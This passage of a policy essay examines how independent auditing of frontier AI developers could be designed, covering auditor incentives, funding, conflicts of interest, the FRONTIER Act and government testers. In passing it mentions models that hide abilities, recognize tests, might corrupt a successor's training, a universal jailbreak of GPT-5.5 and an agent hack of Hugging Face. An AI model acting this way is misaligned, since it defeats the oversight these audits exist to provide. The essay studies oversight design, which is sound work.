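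Repeat measurements can also make honest auditors look dishonest. If ordinary variation causes 10% of honest results to differ from the repeat measurement, an honest auditor with 20 results checked has an 88% chance of at least one mismatch. The Gujarat researchers reduced this problem by averaging the differences across pollutants before setting an auditor's pay. An AI overseer should look for a pattern, such as errors that nearly always favor the developer, and treat a single mismatch as a reason to investigate.

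### Adapting the reform to AI developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Evaluators also specialize. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo Research focuses on deception. If only two groups can test how much a model can help with weapons, random assignment can only choose between those two, and both may be too busy to take the work.

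A small pool of auditors also weakens the threat to revoke a bad auditor's license, since a regulator may have no replacement. Smaller penalties, such as the lower fees in Gujarat, are easier to carry out.

Auditors need time to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, so that auditors don't have to start over each time. A governance body could assign one auditor for two or three years without letting the developer end or renew the contract. But a longer assignment also gives the auditor more time to become friendly with the developer's staff, which is another reason to have someone else repeat the important tests.

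The biggest obstacle is the lack of an agreed method of measurement. In Gujarat, auditors and checkers used the same equipment and standard procedures. AI evaluators use different attack scenarios, scoring rules and prompts, and a developer may update the model partway through a test. Even a single team's result can depend on its scoring rules, as METR's did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If two evaluators disagree, an overseer may be unable to tell which one is wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standardized claims that others can cleanly verify.

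Governance bodies can start by rechecking the results that are easiest to repeat. AI has one advantage over pollution here, because a developer can store an exact copy of the model and its test setup, while a factory can't preserve last month's wastewater. A second tester could rerun a logged test on that copy even after the model's release, when there is less time pressure. If the results differ, a change in the model can't be the reason. The developer would have to prove that the copy is the model it released, for instance with the digital fingerprint described earlier.

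Overseers can also test auditors with a problem whose answer they already know. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), who proposed that an employer sometimes change the conditions at random and see whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an overseer could have researchers train a model to hide a known ability, then give it to the auditor among ordinary models. Finding the ability would show that the auditor's methods can work. An auditor who misses it may be honest but not good enough. This test avoids rewarding auditors merely for agreeing with the person who checks them. However, planted abilities may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

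None of this works for a judgment such as "the overall risk is low". On the forum LessWrong, Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes producing facts from analyzing evidence and argues that the two may need different skills and organizations. A second team can't rerun a judgment as it could a test of a safety filter, but it can review the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. If the two teams disagree, the governance body learns that the evidence leaves room for doubt, which a single confident report could have hidden.

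### Who pays and who chooses

External AI evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and developers. In an appendix table on payment, Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives and the main weakness of each. The alternatives include insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and payments from business customers in high-stakes sectors.

| Who pays | Why the auditor might be honest | Main weakness |
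|---|---|---|
| The developer | It wants a good reputation with the public and regulators | An unfavorable report can cost it the next contract |
| A levy on developers, managed by a regulator | The developer can't cut its fee | The regulator may be slow or under political pressure |
| A levy managed by an industry body | No single developer controls its fee | The developers may jointly prefer lenient auditors |
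| An insurer | The insurer needs accurate estimates of its losses | The insurer has little reason to care about losses beyond what the policy covers |
| Business customers | They want to avoid unsafe products | Each customer can wait for another to pay |
| Philanthropic donors | It doesn't need the developer's money | Donors may own shares in developers, and developers may still control access |

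Who pays the auditor matters less if the developer still chooses it. If developers pay into a common pool but each can pick any licensed firm, firms will still compete to please them, because each selection brings a fee from the pool. A developer can pay the auditor without gaining much influence over it if a regulator chooses the firm and sets the fee in advance. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit-rating agencies that required borrowers to pay upfront. Borrowers couldn't withhold that fee after seeing a bad rating, but they could still take their next deal to another agency.

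Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models yet, because there is little evidence about how they work. They consider payment by insurers or regulators especially worth studying. However, an insurer that excludes AI-related harm has no reason to pay for audits, and one that covers only the first $500 million of losses would gain little from an audit of risks of much larger losses.

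For the claims with the gravest consequences, the Gujarat results support funding audits through a levy and having the regulator assign the auditor. The levy need not be large. At 0.1% of revenue, it would raise $50 million a year from a developer with $50 billion in sales. For comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. New York's amended RAISE Act already makes developers pay for a state office, although not for assigned auditors. Developers should remain free to hire their own testers, who can help them find and fix problems early, but a governance body shouldn't treat those testers' reports as independent verification.

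### What an overseer of auditors adds

After the energy company Enron collapsed, the United States took a different approach to financial audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides which firms may audit, investigates them and sets fines. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, testified in favor of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but the reform didn't pass.

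Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that, despite such changes, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered auditors' incentives. The PCAOB raises the expected penalty for a bad audit, but the auditor still has the same reason to please the client. To deter the auditor in the earlier example, the PCAOB would have to make the auditor expect to lose more than $8 million if exposed, whereas assigning the auditor would remove most of the temptation. The Gujarat experiment can't show how well oversight works without assignment, because every factory had both or neither.

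Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the PCAOB for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of audit quality. Such a body could start work while companies still choose their own auditors, so it would be easier to introduce than a system that assigns auditors to them. It would need the staff and access to repeat audit work itself. Gujarat's regulator could also revoke auditors' certificates, but it rarely had reliable evidence that reports were false.

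### Rules on conflicts of interest

Assigned auditors can still have personal reasons to favor a developer. They may hold its shares, hope to work there or have friends on its staff. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that was founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer may not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

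*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these rules have large gaps. The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but none about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the employment question although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A former OpenAI employee worked on another METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention the past job. These cases show that the checklist misses relevant ties, but not that the ties changed any findings.

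Another gap is that a developer's competitor may own part of its evaluator. Anthropic invested in the AI research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but doesn't bar it from evaluating OpenAI. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a competitor with influence over an evaluator could profit from an unfairly harsh report. Conflict rules therefore need to cover bias against a developer as well as bias in its favor.

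Medical and scientific organizations have stricter rules that AI evaluators could copy. The journal *PNAS* requires authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months. Two American heart associations treat an expert's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one their guidelines cover. Experts with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

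Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. A long cooling-off period would protect independence but, in a field with few experts, would exclude some of the people who best understand how developers test their models. A governance body could instead let people who recently worked for a developer advise an audit team but bar them from writing or approving its conclusions. It should ban job negotiations during an audit, since this would not deprive the field of expertise.

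Donors are harder to regulate. The first part of the series, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes many of the Forum's twelve members as part of a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to the movement. A shared philosophy isn't a financial interest, and most experts on AI risk will have opinions about the subject. A donor's shares in a developer are a more concrete conflict, which evaluators can disclose when they know of it.

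### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving this access. Anthropic's stated criteria include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially.

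In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard.

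The financial argument is less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program got its money from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the RAND money for METR, but concedes this can't be proved.

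Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to watch a company with thousands. Most importantly for a governance body, Anthropic can remove METR at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is the best reply. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automating research. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access eight months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

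METR also discloses the terms of its work in unusual detail. An October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. The reviewers reported that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked without pay and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

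This record is evidence against the claim that METR's ties keep it from criticizing Anthropic. But it doesn't show what a less connected evaluator would have written, and readers can't see any criticism that METR decided not to make. Finding that Anthropic had to delay a valuable model would also strain the relationship far more than finding that a report was poorly argued.

METR itself once rejected the role that Gyges says it can't fill. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR said that these had been informal pilots and that it had not meant to claim it was auditing anyone or providing "meaningful oversight" (quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*). Its work has become much more extensive since then, but Anthropic still decides whether it continues.

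Governance bodies can use METR's expertise without relying on that decision. A law could guarantee the evaluator's access for a fixed term and let only the regulator end it early. A levy could pay for the computing time, so the evaluator would not need free model use. The regulator could have staff without close ties to the developer sign the conclusions, and have a second organization repeat the tests behind the most important results. METR would still be too small to examine everything, so the regulator would have to assign it a few specific claims and find other evaluators for the rest.

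## Dividing authority between regulators, licensed auditors and government testers

METR can examine Anthropic's models only as long as Anthropic allows it, and the same is true of other evaluators who work under contract with a developer. Continuing verification against a developer's wishes requires legal authority. A legislature can give that authority to a regulator, to government-licensed private auditors, or to a government institute that tests models itself.

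| | Regulator | Licensed private auditor | Government testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can demand records, impose penalties and, under some laws, stop a model | Sees what the law opens to it, and reports what it finds | None in Britain or the United States, where developers take part by choice |
| Expertise | Good at investigation, but struggles to match developers' salaries | Can pay specialists well, but few exist | Strong technical staff, with access to state secrets about weapons |
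| Speed | Slow to write rules, but can act fast in an emergency | Can change its methods without new legislation | Can test a model in the weeks before release |
| Funding | Taxes or a levy | Fees, usually from the developer | Taxes |
| Main threat to its independence | Lobbying and political pressure | The wish to keep clients | Ministers, and developers who can withhold the next model |

A law can change most of these entries. The EU's AI Office, for example, is a regulator that can also test. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, examine a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

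### A market for private regulators

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed licensed private regulators for AI in a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Their scheme works in four steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private firms that can show they are able to achieve this outcome, each with its own methods.
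3. Every AI company must buy the services of a licensed firm, but can choose which one.
4. The government watches the results and takes away the licenses of firms that fail.

Legislatures write technical rules slowly and can't easily hire the people who understand the technology. A private regulator can pay those people, invest in testing tools and replace a method that stops working. Several private regulators would compete to find cheaper ways to reach the same outcome, and the government would only have to supervise a few regulators instead of every product.

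The scheme depends on the fourth step, which is much easier for car accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a careful firm's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient firm's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the careful firm has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one an 82% chance. The government can't tell them apart by results, so it has to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply. If it can't judge their methods either, developers will tend to choose the lenient firm, just as Gujarat's factories had reason to choose lenient auditors.

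### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is the most developed American version of this idea. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

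| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
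| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development, over three years | Retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor needs no license and checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses, has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. The IVO's review addresses Gallagher's complaint that a company can pass an audit by writing a framework that is easy to follow.

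An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post filled by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if, for example, the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete.

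An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

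The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill does not make these checks routine or random, so their value would depend on how often officials ordered them.

Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill, but the text has several weaknesses. The developer still chooses and pays its IVO, and the Gujarat results suggest that a license alone won't remove the pressure this creates. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Few firms might take the work without that protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it leaves IVOs with little reason to be careful beyond the threat of losing their license.

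The standard that IVOs apply is also loose. Protections are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose analysts expect a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimate a 1% chance that it causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. An extra safeguard costing $100 million might cut the chance to 0.1%, but the standard doesn't require it. A developer could also make its model more likely to pass by forecasting larger benefits. The Under Secretary could close some of these gaps by setting strict minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments.

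The developer must respond to an IVO's recommendations within 14 days, and the IVO then gives its opinion of the response. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations.

The tiers could miss some dangerous developers. A company that spent $10 billion on development but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and avoid an audit, because the higher tiers also require revenue. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law could not easily adapt if dangerous models became much cheaper to train.

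The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan still listed its referral to two House committees as the latest action, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

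### Rival proposals

Many people now want outsiders to assess AI developers, but they disagree about who should do it and with what powers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and industry. It warns that effective assessment is an open technical and policy problem, because evaluations often don't measure what assessors want to know.

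Illinois went furthest among the states. Its SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits of large frontier developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, would have an auditor report whether a model complies with the company's safety plans, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

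Two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Before the draft came out, Representative Sam Liccardo had refused to co-sponsor Obernolte's bill because he thought it lacked the requirements needed for "a race to the top, to safety".

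Developers have made proposals too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law, preempt the states, and strengthen the federal government's testing center. In September, OpenAI also backed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and proposes that the government be able to block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

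### Whether a federal law should replace state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The June draft would have left those laws in place, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft would have preempted other state rules for three years, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date.

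A single federal law has practical advantages. Evaluators are scarce, and if several states each required an audit, evaluators would spend much of their time repeating similar work. The federal government also knows far more about weapons than a state does. States would keep some influence, because their attorneys general could ask to receive developers' reports and could sue for penalties.

The federal bill is also stricter than California's law in some ways. It requires audits, and it counts losing control of a model as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. It would therefore probably have covered the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which fell below California's threshold.

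But the bill would weaken California's ban on false statements. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill would bar frontier developers only from knowingly making false statements in their reports on new models, though very large developers would also face penalties for misrepresentations in their responses to IVOs.

Timing is a bigger concern for those who want to keep the state laws. The preemption clause has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and no very large developer would need an IVO until a year after the first license. If officials took the full six months allowed for writing the licensing rules, IVO assessments would not become mandatory for at least 18 months. States could do little in the meantime, unless courts interpreted "new" obligations to exclude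 those in laws already in force.

Preemption also prevents states from stepping in if the federal office does its job badly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate frontier AI. An administration with that attitude could license lenient IVOs, or very few, and no state could then require a stricter audit. Congress could reduce this risk by keeping each state law in force until the corresponding federal duty begins, and by restoring the states' power if the federal office misses its deadlines.

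### What government testers can and can't do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models from leading developers, often before release. Neither is a regulator. AISI has no statutory powers and doesn't certify models as safe. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, works through voluntary agreements. A developer can refuse to share a model with either of them, or share it and then release it regardless of the test results.

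Government tests can still lead a developer to change its product. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, AISI found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. In six hours, AISI's experts also found a "universal jailbreak", a way around OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and reported that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak.

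AISI could not check this because it was unable to test the final configuration properly. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts, but objected to a company making the final decision on a dangerous product before an available, competent government tester had finished.

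In principle, a law could easily fix this problem by giving the tester a right to examine the exact configuration that customers will get, for a fixed number of days before launch. If the developer changed the safeguards, the tester would get a few more days to attack the new version. Without such a right, a developer benefits from sharing the model late, because it can still report that a government institute tested the model.

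The United States moved towards earlier government access to AI models in June 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an executive order lets the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to be covered, and developers can then submit those models voluntarily. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government gets access for up to 30 days before release.

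The government finished the detailed framework in August but reportedly declined to publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of tests for cyberweapons could help attackers. But outsiders can't tell what a developer has agreed to or what happens if a test goes badly, so they can't judge how much to trust a claim of government testing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organizations asked the White House to release the framework while Congress is writing its own rules.

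Government testers also depend on politicians. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him as he was starting the job with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Transformer gave no reason for the change, and Fall may be a good director. But a tester whose findings could embarrass a minister or a favored company needs more protection, such as a fixed term for its director and a budget set for several years.

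### Giving a regulator the power to stop a model

The American government has already stopped AI models without a law written for the purpose. According to the Center for American Progress, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Anthropic released later versions in September. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, so a developer can't easily predict what evidence would trigger them or how to get them lifted.

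The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised orders when the government's reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. After a preliminary finding, the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A further order would need a full written justification and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to defend the order, and could later go to court.

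Dario Amodei wants the government to be able to act earlier. In June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported, Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and the automation of AI research. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation with these parts:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
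- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development. The argument for controlling training as well as release is that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. It might be stolen, or the company might use it to build a more dangerous successor faster than anyone can test it. A regulator that can act only at release would be too late to prevent either. Mandatory rules would also ease the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its own promise to pause, because rivals would have to follow them too.

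David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors or avoid tougher rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation, because a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of people who each have little at stake.

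24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that Sacks objected in October to an earlier draft, written by Anthropic, because it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed limit on computing does reach more companies each year as chips get cheaper. Sacks would rather discipline developers through product liability than through an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). But liability deters catastrophes much less effectively than ordinary faults.

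The cost of audits is probably not the main barrier to new companies. Suppose a yearly audit costs $5 million. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier spends at least $1 billion over three years, so the audit would take at most about 1.5% of its development budget. For a company that spends $30 billion a year, the share is under 0.02%. This difference favors the bigger company, but it would hardly keep the smaller one out. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, similarly argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

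Delay could do more harm to competition. A company that newly qualifies as very large has 90 days to retain an IVO, and its established rivals may already have hired the best ones. An approval system would add to the rivals' advantage, since they can sell their existing models while they wait for approval, but a new company may have nothing else to sell. A regulator can limit the damage by reserving auditors' time for newcomers and setting deadlines for its own decisions.

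Critics of the industry also worry about capture, for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. On this view, the danger is that companies will get rules they find acceptable when the public needs stricter ones.

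Neither critic has to show that Amodei is insincere, and a self-interested proposal can still be good. Power to block training would apply to Anthropic's next model as much as to anyone else's. Details such as who writes the tests, who sits on the expert panels and whether a threshold falls conveniently between the leading company and its closest rival deserve more suspicion. Before adopting any company's suggested wording, a legislature can publish it and ask smaller developers and outside researchers to respond.

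Politicians could also misuse the power to stop a model by using it to punish a company. Besides applying export controls to Anthropic's models, the Trump administration labeled the company a supply-chain risk while the two were in dispute. The administration may have had good reasons, but the risk of misuse makes written findings, short expiry dates and a quick hearing as important as the power itself.

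### The voluntary alternative

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that asks for four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluation and independent supervision by its board. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which matches his view, reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that safety is the developers' job. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

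The accord has advantages over a law. It didn't have to pass Congress, and it doesn't displace any state law. Its signatories include Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. It also lets companies change their methods as they learn, which is useful while evaluators still disagree about how to measure the most serious risks.

The accord provides little verification, however. Each company can choose its evaluators and decide for itself whether it has kept its word. A company also gets credit as soon as it signs, before anyone has checked anything. The White House could make the accord more useful by asking each signatory to publish, by a fixed date, the names of its evaluators, the claims they will check and the results they are allowed to report. Readers could then at least see which companies had done nothing. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so a poor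 response could strengthen the case for them.

### Which institution should do which task

Licensed auditors are best suited to the labor-intensive work inside a company, such as reading test logs, interviewing staff, inspecting security and finding out whether managers follow the safety framework. This work takes months and needs less secret knowledge than a weapons test. A governance body can also license auditors for narrow tasks, so that an organization with experience only in cybersecurity isn't asked to judge biological risks.

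Government testers should examine the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, especially those that can't be checked without classified information about weapons. They can also keep a set of secret test questions, repeat a sample of the auditors' work, and plant hidden abilities in models to see whether the auditors find them. To do this, they need a legal right to test the final version of a model, which neither AISI nor CAISI has today.

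The office that checks auditors' work should be separate from the one that licenses them, because officials who have licensed an auditor may not want to discover that it missed something. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensing office would be in the Commerce Department alongside CAISI, and both would answer to the same Secretary. Congress could assign the rechecking to a body outside the department.

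The regulator should decide which claims developers must make, assign the auditors and act on the results. Only a public official should be able to stop a model, because courts can review an official's decision and voters can remove the government responsible for it. An auditor or tester can establish that a safeguard fails, but whether the failure justifies withdrawing a product that millions of people use is partly a political question.

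Under this division, OpenAI would have filed a claim that GPT-5.5's safeguards stop serious cyber misuse, along with the exact configuration it planned to release. A government tester would have found the jailbreak, as AISI did, and would then have had a guaranteed week to attack the repaired version. If the tester needed longer, the regulator could have let OpenAI launch the model with its riskiest cyber abilities available only to vetted users. After the launch, a licensed auditor would have used the company's records to check how often attackers got past the safeguards and how quickly OpenAI noticed.

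## Giving evaluators access and the right to publish

An auditor with a legal mandate can still fail if the developer shows it the wrong things, or if it has no right to disclose what it finds. During 2026, several developers gave outside evaluators deeper access than before, under private agreements that differ in how they handle these two problems. A governance body that has to write such terms into law can learn from these agreements.

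### What an evaluator has to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is too late. A model can do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by trying to corrupt its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. A finished model may also recognize that it is being tested. Apollo's main example is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development than a final test would take place. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the example supports the conclusion.

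Evaluators also need original records instead of summaries. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the broad questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake that a reader can't find from the totals alone.

Outsiders can't check some claims using only public products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz considers that argument untenable once the models Anthropic uses only internally are included. An evaluator who wants to know how fast a company is advancing therefore needs test scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff started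 using them.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that employee-like access would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk directly to staff. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Evaluators need more than access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that their expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who reads thousands of internal messages may understand the company well but produce nothing that a second team could check.

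### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Particular AI systems, for a limited time, with some non-public information | Much of what the company provides | Yes. It matches the best current practice |
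| 2 | The wider organization as well as its systems, with deeper access | Less, because the auditor checks more of the company's statements against other evidence | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Enough to detect serious deception by the company | Little that could change the conclusion | Not yet |
| 4 | The company's activities continuously, with checks that would withstand determined deception | As little as possible | Not yet. It would need new technology |

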